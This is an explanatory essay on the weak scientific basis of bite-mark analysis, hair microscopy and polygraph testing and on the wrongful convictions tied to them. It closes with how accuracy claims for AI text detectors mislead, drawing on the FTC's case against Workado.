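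The examiners answered three questions that come before any comparison with a suspect's teeth. Was there enough evidence to give an opinion on whether the injury was a human bite? Was it a human bite, suggestive of one, or not one? Did it show distinct arches and individual tooth marks? All 39 examiners gave the same answer to the first question in only 4 of the 100 cases, and at least 90 percent agreed in 20. Agreement stayed that high through the second question in 16 cases and through the third in 8.

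These figures come from *A bite mark matching advocacy group just conducted a study* (Balko, 2015), which draws on the raw data and on calculations by the Innocence Project, a group that represents convicted people and campaigns against bite mark evidence. NIST's review repeats the final figure of 8 percent.

The study measured agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody knew what had really caused many of the photographed injuries. But disagreement still sets a minimum for the number of errors. If 24 of 39 examiners call an injury a human bite and 15 say it is not, at least 15 are wrong. In a 2016 British study by Reesu and Brown, examiners also changed their own opinions when they saw the same injuries again eight weeks later.

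According to Balko, sources inside the board said that David Senn, a leading defender of the method who had helped design the study, at first wanted to cancel its presentation. The board went ahead with the presentation but put off publishing the results until it could revise the study's design and run it again. The Texas Forensic Science Commission, a state body that investigates forensic work, attributed the delay to "political and organizational pressures".

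### The odontologists' reply

Three professional bodies answered NIST in *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, published by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences. They accepted many of the report's details but thought its conclusions far too broad. They wrote that odontologists had long since stopped naming a biter, and that the known misidentifications dated from the 1980s and 1990s. They also thought NIST was wrong to focus on whether teeth are unique, because height and eye colour aren't unique either and both help to narrow a search. Perhaps a dentist could still tell an adult's bite from a child's, or clear a suspect whose teeth plainly could not have made the mark.

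A trait need not be unique to clear a suspect. A blood group shared by millions can do so, but only because the laboratory knows that a person's blood group will come out the same each time. If skin can change the apparent width of a tooth by half, a suspect may have left a mark that does not fit his teeth. Exclusions therefore need testing as much as matches do. When an examiner reports that he cannot exclude the defendant, a juror will also want to know how many other people he could not have excluded, but nobody has the population data to answer.

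The age of the known errors is not very reassuring either, since these cases commonly take decades to unravel. The odontologists have a stronger point about the difficulty of research. Ethics boards are understandably reluctant to let scientists bite volunteers hard enough to injure them, and without such bites researchers struggle to collect realistic marks with known biters. This explains why good evidence is scarce, but it gives a court no reason to proceed without it. The odontologists also complain that NIST relied on an unpublished study that no journal had reviewed. If they mean Freeman and Pretty's, the odontology board itself had chosen not to publish it.

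Some practitioners have retreated to a narrower claim. In 2017 the dentists Richard Souviron and Leslie Haller gave up comparison as unsound but defended what they called analysis, which meant judging whether an injury is a human bite, whether an adult or a child made it, and whether it was affectionate or violent. *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023) asks for experiments showing that anyone can make these judgements reliably. Freeman and Pretty had tested the most basic one, with poor results. Soon after NIST finished its review, the national body that organises forensic standards barred its odontology subcommittee from writing standards on recognising, comparing or identifying bite marks.

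### From *Marx* to settled law

Bite marks became accepted evidence through a series of court rulings, the first important one being *People v. Marx* (1975). Dentists had compared the defendant's teeth with a mark on a murdered woman's nose, and they described the bite as exceptionally clear. The California appeals court accepted that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks. But it reasoned that anyone could check the dentists' work by looking at the models and photographs, so it did not hold the evidence to *Frye*'s requirement of general acceptance.

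Later courts cited *Marx*, and then one another, without repeating its caution. In 1976 an Illinois court called bite-mark identification "a logical extension of the accepted principle that each person's dentition is unique". That principle came from identifying the dead with full sets of teeth and X-rays, and the court extended it to the marks of a few tooth edges in skin. In 1980 a Missouri court spoke of an "exact science". The following year New York's highest court held that the scientific community had established the method's reliability well enough that prosecutors need not prove it again in each case. West Virginia's highest court ruled in 1988 that trial judges could take judicial notice of its reliability, which means treating it as beyond reasonable dispute. In 1989 a Michigan court said that other jurisdictions had "extensively reviewed" the science. Courts had written a good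 deal about bite marks by then, but researchers had still not done the studies that would show whether the method worked.

Dentists set up the American Board of Forensic Odontology in 1976, a year after *Marx*. Courts could now hear from certified specialists, and under *Frye* the specialists' own agreement could count as general acceptance. Certification gave a dentist authority in court, but it did not show that the dentist could identify a biter. According to Balko, the board's examiners graded candidates on how they carried out the analysis, not on whether they matched a mark to the right teeth.

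The courts also influenced the dentists. Michael Saks, whom Giannelli quotes, argued that the courts had convinced odontologists of their skill, rather than the reverse. In his account, odontologists had doubts at first, and the courts persuaded them by admitting their testimony. After that, a judge who asked the profession whether the method was sound would hear an opinion that earlier judges had helped to form.

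This pattern continued after both *Daubert* and the critical scientific reviews. At a 2013 hearing in New York, Senn defended the method for the prosecution, and the judge admitted it. In a 2017 Pennsylvania case, prosecutors told the judge that no other court had prohibited bite-mark evidence because of the recent reports, and the judge admitted it with limits. In April of that year, Keith Harward told a national commission on forensic science that he had spent 33 years in prison because of bite-mark evidence before DNA cleared him. The next day, the chairman of the National District Attorneys Association told the same commission that his organisation considered bite marks "reliable science".

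### Why judges follow each other

The law professor Sara Gordon (2026) argues in *Old habits die hard* that judges who say they are deferring to precedent may partly be acting on cognitive biases. The first bias she names is the information cascade.

A cascade can begin when people decide one after another and see earlier decisions but not how good the reasons for them were. Suppose a forensic method is worthless, and a judge who studies it alone will recognise this 60 percent of the time. The chance that the first two judges both get it wrong and admit the evidence is 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). The third judge has doubts, but two colleagues disagree with her and she has no reason to think herself wiser than they are, so she admits it too. Every later judge reasons the same way, whatever they privately think, so a hundred rulings contain no more information than the first two. If 101 judges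 had each decided independently, a majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

The history of bite marks was worse than this model, because the judges in *Marx* had mostly avoided the question of whether the method was scientifically sound. They had not concluded that it was, but later courts treated their decision as though they had.

Gordon also points to status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, and omission bias, the tendency to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. A judge who excludes bite mark evidence may feel responsible if a murder suspect then goes free. If she admits it, as every court before her has done, a wrongful conviction may feel like someone else's mistake. Gordon (2025) adds the bias blind spot, the tendency to notice bias in others but not in oneself, which could keep judges from recognizing these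 biases in their own decisions.

All of this is plausible, but judges might behave the same way without any bias. Nancy Gertner, a former federal judge quoted by Giannelli, noted that a busy trial judge can cite decades of case law to justify refusing a hearing, and can expect the appeals court to uphold the refusal. Following precedent is then a sensible way to manage a crowded calendar. The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Gordon recommends educating judges about science and bias, training them to counteract bias, and appointing a more diverse bench. Those measures could help a judge who misjudges the evidence, but they would not give an overworked judge more time or make an appeals court more likely to reverse her.

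Courts also have good reasons to follow precedent. A trial judge must generally follow the higher courts of her state, and people can plan their lives only if the law stays fairly stable. Following precedent can make sense for scientific evidence too. If one court has examined the studies and heard from good scientists on both sides, the next court gains little by doing so again.

But this defence assumes that somebody examined the evidence the first time, and that later courts will look again if the evidence changes. It also suits questions of law much better than questions of fact. A state's highest court can settle what counts as burglary because it has the authority to say what the law is, but it has no such authority over how skin stretches.

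Courts also answer critics by saying that the adversarial trial's job is to expose weak forensic evidence. In *Forensic Science Identification Evidence*, Cooper finds this argument running through American decisions. On this view, a judge can safely admit a doubtful method because the defence will cross-examine the expert and call its own. That may work when the defence has money and the weakness is easy to explain, but it did not save Charles McCrory.

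### When the science falls and the conviction stands

In May 1985 someone beat and stabbed McCrory's wife, Julie Bonds, to death in her home in Andalusia, Alabama. The couple had separated and McCrory was having an affair, so the police suspected him at once. They searched his house and car but found nothing connecting him to the killing. According to The Intercept's *There's a Junk Science Crisis in Criminal Convictions* (2024), they also overlooked a man who worked next to Bonds's house and, a few weeks later, broke into another local woman's home and raped her.

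The physical case against McCrory rested on two small marks on his wife's skin. Souviron, who had recently been a star witness at the trial of the serial killer Ted Bundy, at first said that he could not definitively link them to McCrory. At McCrory's trial he said that they matched, and the jury convicted McCrory. His lawyer, Larry Grissett, recalled in *Prosecutors Want to Keep a Man in Prison for His Wife’s Murder* (Segura and Smith, 2026) that he had brought his own dentist to listen, and that the dentist thought the testimony preposterous.

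More than thirty years later, Souviron withdrew his testimony in a sworn statement, writing that he no longer believed there was a valid scientific basis for connecting the marks to any particular person. At a hearing in 2021, two leading forensic dentists who had once believed in the method testified that it had no scientific foundation. The Innocence Project's *What to Know About Charles McCrory* reports that an independent expert also testified that the marks were not bites. The prosecution presented no evidence in reply. The judge still refused a new trial, and Alabama's Court of Criminal Appeals upheld the decision.

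A court can reach that result because the legal question changes after a conviction. At trial the prosecution must prove guilt, but once the appeals are over, the prisoner has to give the court a reason to reopen the case. The law has good reasons to favour finality at that point, since witnesses die, memories fade, and a victim's family should not have to expect a new trial every few years. But these rules work badly when a whole field of science has changed.

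One obstacle is the harmless-error rule, under which a court lets a verdict stand if it decides that a mistake at the trial did not affect the outcome. Prisoners with new evidence usually have to show that it would probably have changed the result. Either way, a judge has to guess what the jury would have done without the discredited testimony. In McCrory's case, the prosecutor argued that Souviron's testimony hardly mattered, because jurors could have compared the marks with the moulds of McCrory's teeth and seen for themselves that they fitted. The judges in *Marx* had relied on much the same idea. It assumes that the marks were bites, that skin had recorded them accurately and that untrained people could read them. Certified examiners have not been able to support these assumptions.

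Deadlines are another obstacle. Federal law, for example, generally gives a state prisoner one year to bring a claim, running from the end of his appeals or from when he could have discovered the facts behind it. That rule makes sense for a hidden witness or a lost murder weapon, which someone finds on a particular day, but doubts about a forensic method accumulate over years. Alabama argued that McCrory should have raised the issue in 2002, when his lawyers found a Newsweek article that questioned bite marks. But the scientific consensus had not yet changed, and a court could easily have told him that one magazine article proved nothing. The Intercept (2022) reported that prosecutors also argued he could not challenge Souviron's testimony again because he had already done so in an earlier appeal.

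Alabama's position, according to The Intercept, was that courts had approved bite-mark evidence in the 1980s and that state law still recognised it. The state did not need to defend the science. In July 2024 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed because lower federal courts had not yet considered enough such claims, but she wrote separately that hundreds or even thousands of innocent people might be in prison on discredited forensic evidence. She urged legislatures to act without waiting for the Court, as Texas and a few other states already had.

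Two other men have since won their cases. On June 29, 2026, the Louisiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld a decision to throw out Jimmie Duncan's 1998 conviction for murdering his girlfriend's young daughter. One justice called the evidence against him "scientifically indefensible" (Webster, 2026, *Louisiana Supreme Court Frees Death Row Prisoner*). Duncan had spent 27 years on death row and had been out on bail since December 2025. His case involved alleged fabrication as well as a weak method. *He Was Convicted Based on Allegedly Fabricated Bite Mark Analysis* (Webster, 2025) describes a 1993 video in which the dentist Michael West repeatedly grinds a mould of Duncan's teeth into the dead child's face and arm. Duncan's lawyers argued that this had produced the marks. West did not testify at the trial because the ABFO had suspended him for misidentifying tooth marks in other work.

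Robert Lyons left custody in Oregon in July 2026, a month after a court vacated his conviction. *A 1989 Eugene murder conviction relied on junk science* (Wilson, 2026) reports that police arrested him in 1989 for the murder of Lori Stabenow and relied on bite-mark analysis. The Innocence Project now counts at least 42 wrongful convictions and indictments to which bite marks contributed. Defenders of the method have often blamed such cases on rogue or incompetent examiners, an explanation that might fit West but not Souviron, one of the best-known practitioners in the country.

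The federal judge R. Austin Huffaker Jr. overturned McCrory's conviction on September 21, 2026. He called the case against McCrory "thin" and bite-mark analysis "grossly unreliable", and wrote that a court would not admit the evidence today. He gave Alabama six months to begin a retrial or release McCrory. The following month, the state's attorney general asked him to reconsider. McCrory's lawyers had asked for his release on bond in the meantime, but Segura and Smith reported at the end of October, 41 years after the trial, that he was still in prison.

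## Hair microscopy: how errors stay hidden

DNA testing exposed many of the known mistakes in bite-mark cases, usually decades after the trial. It also exposed mistakes in hair comparison, and because a hair carries its owner's DNA, researchers could retest a batch of old comparisons and count how many were wrong. Before anyone did that, a hair examiner could work a whole career without learning of a single mistake.

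In 1980 Santae Tribble, aged 17, went on trial in Washington, D.C., for the murder of a 63-year-old man. *Bad Hair*, an article from the University of Virginia's law school, describes how little evidence there was. A police informant said that Tribble had admitted taking part, while several witnesses said he had been at his mother's home in Maryland. An FBI analyst also linked Tribble to hair from a stocking mask the killer had discarded nearby. The jury convicted him. According to Mental Floss, DNA tests in 2012 showed that the hairs came from three other people and a dog, after Tribble had spent more than two decades in prison.

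### What the examiner sees

Suppose police find a brown hair on a victim's coat and have a suspect. According to Houck's *Forensic Hair Comparisons*, a set of slides for the National Academies, an examiner then checks that the hair is human and works out which part of the body it came from, since head and pubic hairs carry the most information. The examiner may reject a hair that is too short, too pale or too damaged, and also needs at least 25 to 50 hairs from all over the suspect's head, because hairs from the same head vary.

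He then looks at the hair from the coat and a hair from the suspect side by side, through two microscopes joined by an optical bridge. He compares the size of the pigment granules and whether they lie in clumps or streaks. He checks whether the medulla, the hair's central core, is continuous, broken or absent. He also compares the thickness of the outer layer and changes in width along the shaft, and looks for a cut or split tip and signs of dye. If the hair from the coat falls within the range he sees in the suspect's sample, he reports an association, or "match". He can also exclude the suspect or call the comparison inconclusive.

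For reporting an association, Houck suggests writing that the hair "could have come from the same source" and noting that hair comparison cannot positively identify anyone. Guidelines published by ASTEE, the society of trace evidence examiners, also rule out tracing a hair to one person and excluding everyone else.

When an examiner says a hair could have come from a suspect, the strength of that evidence depends on how many other people's hair would also match. In a city of 500,000 people, features shared by one person in ten would leave 50,000 possible sources, while features shared by one in 10,000 would leave 50. Nobody has measured which frequency is closer to the truth for any particular hair, so neither the examiner nor the jury can say how far a match should raise their suspicion.

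Houck compares hair with blood groups. A bloodstain and a suspect may both be A positive, and if DNA later shows that the blood came from someone else, the blood typing was still correct. But laboratories know that roughly a third of Americans are A positive, so they can tell a jury how weak that evidence is. In 2016 the Justice Department made an argument like Houck's in a paper supporting its draft rules for hair testimony. The department wrote that an examiner who associated a hair with the wrong person had run into a "limitation of the science" rather than made an error. PCAST called that disingenuous, because prosecutors tell juries about a match so that it will count against the defendant.

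PCAST went further and judged a match worthless as evidence unless someone had measured how accurate the method was. The evidence scholar David Kaye disagrees, arguing in *Ultracrepidarianism in Forensic Science* (2015) that a match can be at least slightly informative about where a hair came from. That seems right, since a method that can distinguish coarse black hair from fine blond hair must rule out some people. But a juror who hears only that two hairs are microscopically indistinguishable cannot know that the evidence may be weak.

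### The early studies

The Justice Department relied mainly on three studies by B. D. Gaudette, published in 1974, 1976 and 1978, to support the method. In the 1974 study, written with a colleague, one examiner classified 861 head hairs from 100 people, then compared the most similar pairs under a microscope. There were 370,230 pairs of hairs from different people, and the examiner could not tell the hairs apart in nine of them. That suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 40,000.

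But the examiner knew that every pair came from two different people. Someone who answered "different" every time without looking would have scored perfectly. In 1990 two scientists from the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's laboratory used a similar design but also included pairs from the same head. False matches were again very rare. But of 15 same-person pairs, both examiners recognised only two. They often classified the same hair differently, and each was inconsistent from one day to the next.

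In 1978 Gaudette had tried a test closer to casework. He gave three trainees a hair each and asked them to find any matches among 100 reference hairs from 100 people. They declared six matches, and three were wrong, all made by the same trainee. After talking to colleagues, he withdrew one of the wrong matches but kept the other two. Gaudette examined those two hairs and eliminated one. Another experienced examiner eliminated only the one Gaudette had kept. When the Justice Department described the study in 2016, it reported one error by this trainee instead of three.

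### What the FBI review counted

In 2012, after several exonerations like Tribble's, the Justice Department and the FBI began to review old hair cases with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). They identified nearly 3,000 cases. The review concentrated on work done before 2000, when the FBI began routinely testing hairs for mitochondrial DNA (NACDL, 2015).

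The reviewers looked for state and federal cases in which an FBI examiner's hair comparison had linked a defendant to a crime, so their sample of comparisons was not random. They read the transcript of the examiner's testimony if the case had gone to trial, but had only the laboratory report if the defendant had pleaded guilty.

They were looking for statements that "exceeded the limits of the science", and Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) describes three types. Some examiners stated or implied that a hair came from one particular person. Some gave a probability or another statistical weight, although no data supported one. Others cited the number of hairs or cases they had worked on as a reason to believe the match. CSIDDS's *Testimony of an FBI hair analyst* (2015) reproduces an example in which a prosecutor asked how often hairs from different people might look the same. The examiner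 answered that it was "highly unlikely" and cited his own 10,000 hair examinations.

By mid-April 2015 the FBI had reviewed more than 500 cases. The Innocence Project's *FBI Agents Gave Erroneous Testimony* reports that prosecutors had used examiners' testimony against the defendant in 268 trials, and that reviewers found erroneous statements in 257 of these (96 percent). At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences. Reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases, and nine of the defendants had already been executed. Of the 28 FBI examiners involved, 26 had given flawed testimony or submitted flawed reports.

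These figures count errors in what examiners said, not wrong matches. An examiner who linked a hair to its true owner but told the jury it could have come from nobody else counts as having made an error, while one who linked a hair to an innocent man and said only that it "could have" been his does not. Kaye adds that the figure may be unreliable even as a measure of overstatement, and he wanted the reviewers to release their materials so that outsiders could check. The errors nearly always favoured the prosecution, but this was almost inevitable because the review had selected testimony that hurt the defendant. Some news reports nonetheless treated it as a sign of bias.

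The overstatements still matter because jurors could not have corrected them. They may also have spread well beyond the FBI. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *FBI Admits Flawed Forensic Testimony Affected at Least 32 Death Penalty Cases* (2015), the bureau's examiners had trained between 500 and 1,000 state and local analysts. A defence lawyer seeking a second opinion could easily have ended up with an analyst who had the same training.

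### Rechecking the hairs

Finding out how many matches were wrong required testing the hairs themselves. In *Correlation of microscopic and mitochondrial DNA analysis of hairs*, Houck and Budowle (2002) did this with mitochondrial DNA for 170 FBI Laboratory examinations of hairs received between 1996 and 2000. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to child, and laboratories can usually recover it from a hair that has no living root. If it differs from a person's, the hair almost certainly came from someone else, but if it agrees, the hair could also have come from a relative on the mother's side or an unrelated person with the same type.

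The North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission has posted a hair analyst's slides that reproduce the full results. The table below combines inconclusive and insufficient DNA results in one column.

| Result under the microscope | DNA agrees | DNA excludes the person | No clear DNA result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 69 | 9 | 2 | 80 |
| Inconclusive | 15 | 20 | 2 | 37 |
| Exclusion | 0 | 17 | 2 | 19 |
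| Not compared | 13 | 18 | 3 | 34 |
| Total | 97 | 64 | 9 | 170 |

Examiners had associated 80 hairs with a person, and DNA testing showed that nine of these (11 percent) came from somebody else. The true share of false associations may be higher, because some of the 69 hairs whose DNA matched could also have come from other people.

The false positive rate has a different denominator because it counts only hairs that came from someone else. Examiners gave a definite answer for 26 of these hairs and got 9 wrong, or 35 percent. Including the 20 inconclusive comparisons lowers the rate to 9 of 46, or 20 percent. Because these numbers are small, the true rate behind the 35 percent could be anywhere from about a fifth to more than a half.

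Only 11 percent of the associations were false, despite the high false positive rate, because most of the hairs probably did come from the person under suspicion. Of the 95 hairs with a definite answer from both methods, DNA associated 69 with that person. In cases with weaker suspects, a much larger share of the same examiners' matches would have been wrong. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 hairs came from the suspect, and examiners correctly associated 82 percent of those (69 of 84 in the table) and wrongly associated 20 percent of the rest. They would report 82 true associations and 180 false ones, so about two-thirds of their matches would be wrong. The 11 percent figure therefore reflects the FBI's mix of cases in the late 1990s as much as the method itself.

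Houck and Budowle viewed their results favourably. They wrote that "only nine" associations had failed the DNA test, and recommended using the two methods together. That proposal is reasonable, and examiners using the microscope never excluded anyone whose DNA matched. But the Justice Department's 2016 paper reported that DNA had supported about 88 percent of the associations and left out the nine it had contradicted. In a footnote, the department wrote that the study could not give a false positive rate because it did not report how many hairs examiners had correctly excluded. PCAST accepted this, although the full table shows 17 such hairs.

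PCAST called the study a landmark because it was the first to systematically check a large collection of past casework. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Microscopic Hair Comparison* dates the FBI's first use of the method to the 1950s, so the bureau had relied on it for about half a century before anyone counted the false matches.

### Why nobody noticed

Unlike a weather forecaster, who knows by evening whether it rained, a hair examiner doesn't find out whether he was right. He sends a report to the police and may later hear that the suspect went to prison, but nobody tells him whose hair it was. Polygraph examiners don't find out either. Skeptical Inquirer (2005) repeats a story from David Lykken about one who told Minnesota legislators in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had "never been shown to have made a mistake". If nobody checked his results, that record is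 not evidence of accuracy, because an examiner who decided each case by tossing a coin could have claimed the same.

The FBI examiner's 10,000 examinations have the same weakness. If he had matched a hair to the wrong person, he would have remembered it as that person's hair. For his experience to show that different people's hairs rarely look alike, he would have needed to know in each case whether the hairs came from different people.

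A conviction doesn't independently confirm a hair match, because the jury may have convicted because of the match. For 32 years, anyone who compared the laboratory's findings with the verdicts would have counted Tribble's case as a success. Agreement between the examiner and the police can mislead in the same way if the examiner knows whom they suspect. *A Critical Review of the Control Questions Test (CQT)*, by Ben-Shakhar, describes an informal experiment that the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast in 1986. Its producers asked three polygraph examiners which of four employees had stolen some camera equipment, although nothing had been stolen, and told each examiner that a different employee was under suspicion. Each examiner confidently reported that the employee named to him was lying and that the other three were truthful. A client who saw only one of these reports would have thought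 that the test had confirmed his suspicion.

DNA exonerations eventually revealed some errors, but only in convictions for serious crimes where somebody had kept biological evidence and agreed to test it. A man who pleaded guilty to a burglary after hearing about a hair match would rarely get a DNA test. In *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, Garrett and Neufeld read the trial transcripts of 137 people whom DNA later cleared and found that hair comparison was one of the two most common kinds of forensic testimony. Even clear warnings took a long time to have an effect. The Justice Department reported in 1996 that DNA had cleared 28 people, many of them convicted on hair evidence, but the broad review of FBI testimony began 16 years later.

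### Easy tests and inconclusive answers

A laboratory can create its own feedback by giving examiners samples whose source it knows. Many do, and Houck's slides report an error rate below 8 percent for hair examiners in 1995 proficiency tests. But such a test reveals little if the samples are easier than real ones or if examiners take more care because they know they are being tested. PCAST wanted harder tests, mixed into routine casework, with questions that outside scientists could see.

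Studies of firearms examiners, who try to match bullets and cartridge cases to guns, show how a study's design can hide mistakes. PCAST looked at four studies in which examiners had to assign each bullet or cartridge case to a gun from a small set. The examiners gave 10,230 answers and made only two false matches. But the right gun was always in the set, so an examiner who picked the closest one each time could get everything right. In a real case the police may have seized the wrong gun, and then the closest one is a false match. Dropouts can also hide mistakes. In a better-designed study that Kaye discusses, 284 examiners signed up and 218 sent in answers. If the less confident examiners were more likely to drop out, the measured error rate would be too low.

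Inconclusive answers can hide even more. In a 2005 FBI study, examiners made 704 comparisons between cartridge cases or bullets from different guns, and never declared a false match. But they called 97 percent of these comparisons inconclusive and gave a definite answer in only 18. Even examiners with a false positive rate of 15 percent would have about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 18 comparisons without a mistake. (Some laboratories' rules make it very hard to exclude a gun, so the examiners may just have been following policy.)

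There is no single correct way to count inconclusive answers, and the choice can greatly change the results. In the hair study, examiners gave inconclusive answers for 35 of the 130 hairs with a clear DNA result. They were right about 86 hairs, which is 91 percent if those 35 are left out and 66 percent if they are included. But leaving out the inconclusive answers also raises the false positive rate from 20 to 35 percent. Someone defending the method could therefore quote 91 percent accuracy and a 20 percent false positive rate, each correctly calculated, even though only the second figure includes the inconclusive answers.

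An inconclusive answer should not count as a mistake. *A Comparison Study of Hair Examination Methodologies* (2004) tested DNA analysis and microscopy on pubic hairs from known volunteers. DNA analysis correctly matched three out of five and was inconclusive for the others, while microscopy correctly matched four out of five and got the rest wrong. In a criminal case, DNA analysis would be safer because it gave no wrong answers in this test. Polygraph researchers also have to decide how to count inconclusive results. Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) note in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* that the National Research Council's accuracy index ignored inconclusive tests. They preferred a measure that treats an inconclusive result as halfway between right and wrong. The clearest solution is to publish the full table of results, including the inconclusive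 ones, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

### How a useless test can look nearly perfect

Researchers can try to avoid the artificiality of laboratory studies by using real cases in which the truth later became known. This works only if the truth was as likely to become known when the test was wrong as when it was right. If correct results are more likely to be verified than errors are to be discovered, the test looks more accurate than it is, a problem called selective confirmation.

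Polygraph examiners infer lying from bodily reactions. Field studies of their work have often used confessions to establish who was guilty, and Iacono (2001) explains the problem with this in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*. Police tend to use the polygraph when they have little other evidence. They test suspects one at a time until somebody fails, then question that person hard. If he confesses, the case has a verified answer and can go into a study. If he doesn't, the police often treat him as the likely culprit anyway and stop looking.

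Suppose there are 1,000 cases, each with two suspects, one of whom is guilty. The polygraph is useless, and half of suspects fail it whether or not they are guilty. The police test the suspects in random order and stop when one fails. They question everyone who fails, and a fifth of the guilty ones confess. Nobody else confesses.

| | Tests given | Tests a confession verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspect fails (correct) | 375 | 75 |
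| Guilty suspect passes (wrong) | 375 | 0 |
| Innocent suspect passes (correct) | 375 | 25 |
| Innocent suspect fails (wrong) | 375 | 0 |
| Total | 1,500 | 100 |

The 75 verified failures are the guilty suspects who confessed. In 25 of those cases, the police had already tested the innocent suspect, who passed, and the confession also confirms that he was innocent. The test was right in 750 of the 1,500 cases, but researchers can verify only 100 cases, and it was right in all of them.

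A careful researcher will give the 100 charts to a second examiner who knows nothing about the cases, but this only measures whether two examiners read a chart the same way, which they usually do. If the second examiner agrees with the first on 95 charts, the study will report 95 percent accuracy for a test that reveals nothing about guilt. An innocent person who failed and then falsely confessed would also count as a success for the test.

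Christopher Patrick and William Iacono, working with the Canadian police, tried to avoid the problem in one study. They chose cases in which nobody had confessed after the polygraph, and searched the later police files for confessions that came about in some other way. Among suspects whom these confessions cleared, the polygraph had been right 57 percent of the time. They could not calculate its accuracy for guilty suspects, because the police had generally stopped investigating once somebody failed.

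Honts and colleagues object that the argument about confessions is a thought experiment which critics treat as evidence. It is true that the calculation does not show that the polygraph is useless, and laboratory studies, where researchers know who is lying, suggest that it does better than chance. But the calculation does show that a confession-based study could report very high accuracy for either a good test or a worthless one, so its figure cannot tell anyone which kind of test they have. Honts and colleagues also offer evidence of their own. In 138 sets of data, mostly without this problem in the experimental ones, they found that accuracy rose with people's motivation to pass, which suggests that laboratory results may carry over to real investigations. They acknowledge that the field research has limitations. (One of the three, Mark Handler, worked for Converus, the company that makes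 EyeDetect.)

The most direct reply is *Does the Confession Criterion in Case Selection Inflate Polygraph Accuracy Estimates?* (Krapohl, Shull and Ryan, 2002), which drew on 3,349 US Army polygraph examinations. It found no significant difference in how well the polygraph detected guilty suspects who had confessed compared with those investigators had caught in other ways. This is useful evidence against one version of the criticism, that people who confess have unusually clear charts. But if investigators look harder at suspects who fail, the guilty people they catch in other ways will also tend to have failed. And comparing only guilty suspects cannot measure how many innocent people failed and never had a chance to prove their innocence.

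Ben-Shakhar knew of only one study, published by Avital Ginton and colleagues in 1982, that came close to combining realistic conditions with certain knowledge of who was guilty. Most of the guilty participants refused the polygraph or confessed just before it, and only two took it.

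## How an accuracy claim is made and what it leaves out

Companies that sell AI detection tools often advertise a single accuracy figure, such as "98 percent accurate." That figure depends on which samples the company tested or left out, what share of the test samples were AI-generated, and which version of the software it used. It also depends on which mistakes the company counted and how strong a signal it required before flagging anything. Two honest testers can therefore get very different figures for the same product, and the seller can advertise the higher one.

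### A figure from someone else's test

Until June 2024, an Arizona company called Content at Scale, since renamed Workado, advertised that its tool could tell with 98 percent accuracy (98.3 percent in some advertisements) whether a person or an AI had written a text. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, investigated the claim. According to its complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), the tool used a model that students in Norway had trained for an undergraduate thesis and put online for anyone to use. The company had not tested the model on the kinds of text its customers submitted.

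The students wanted to detect machine-written academic prose, so they trained the model on research abstracts, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold the tool mainly to people who write marketing copy. The company said the tool had learned from blog posts and Wikipedia, and could also recognise text from GPT-4, Claude and Bard. The students had used none of these to train the model.

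They posted their results for research abstracts on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and those results are close to the advertised figure. The FTC also found their published results for non-academic text.

| | Research abstracts | Non-academic text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% |
| Sensitivity | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| False positive rate (calculated) | about 3% | about 4% |

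The last row follows from the other two if half the texts in each test were human-written and both figures for non-academic text come from the same test. On those assumptions, the model wrongly flagged human-written text at nearly the same rate in both categories, but it missed almost half of the non-academic AI-written text. According to Hugging Face, the project's non-academic dataset consisted of introductions to Wikipedia articles, so these results don't show how well the model worked on marketing copy.

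The FTC blurred this distinction when it announced the case in April 2025, mislabelling 53 percent as the tool's accuracy. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* reports that an FTC director said the product did no better than a coin toss. A coin toss would flag half of all human writing, whereas this model probably flagged about one human text in 25. The FTC's case doesn't depend on the comparison, since 74.5 percent is still far below 98.3.

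Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's order, which became final in August 2025, requires the company to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. Workado must also post a description of that evidence within a day of making the claim, according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025).

The FTC made a similar complaint about the data behind a face recognition product. IntelliVision, whose software lets people open home security panels with their faces, said it had trained the software on millions of faces and that the software had "zero gender or racial bias". According to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025), the FTC alleged that the company had used images of only about 100,000 people and generated variations of those images. Altered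 pictures of one man may help software recognise him in poor light, but they reveal little about how well it will work on people who look different.

### What a flag means among 10,000 essays

Even an accuracy figure from a suitable test is not enough for a teacher to work out how likely a flagged student is to have used AI. Suppose a college checks 10,000 essays with a detector that flags 90 percent of AI-written essays. The table shows how the results change with the false positive rate and the share of essays written by AI.

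| | 10% AI-written, 1% false positive rate | 10% AI-written, 5% false positive rate | 1% AI-written, 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 900 | 900 | 90 |
| Human-written essays flagged | 90 | 450 | 495 |
| Positive predictive value | 91% | 67% | 15% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.1% | 94.5% | 95.0% |

In the first column, the seller could truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy, and about one in 11 flagged students would be innocent. The second and third columns have almost the same accuracy, but in the third, 495 of the 585 flagged students wrote their own essays.

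Developers often test on equal numbers of human and AI texts, as the Norwegian students seem to have done. This is sensible for measuring sensitivity and the false positive rate, but the resulting positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, applies only where half of the texts are AI-written. On research abstracts, about 97 percent of the flags from the students' model were correct. If the model had the same sensitivity and false positive rate on the college's essays, and only one essay in 100 was AI-written, about 23 percent of its flags would be correct.

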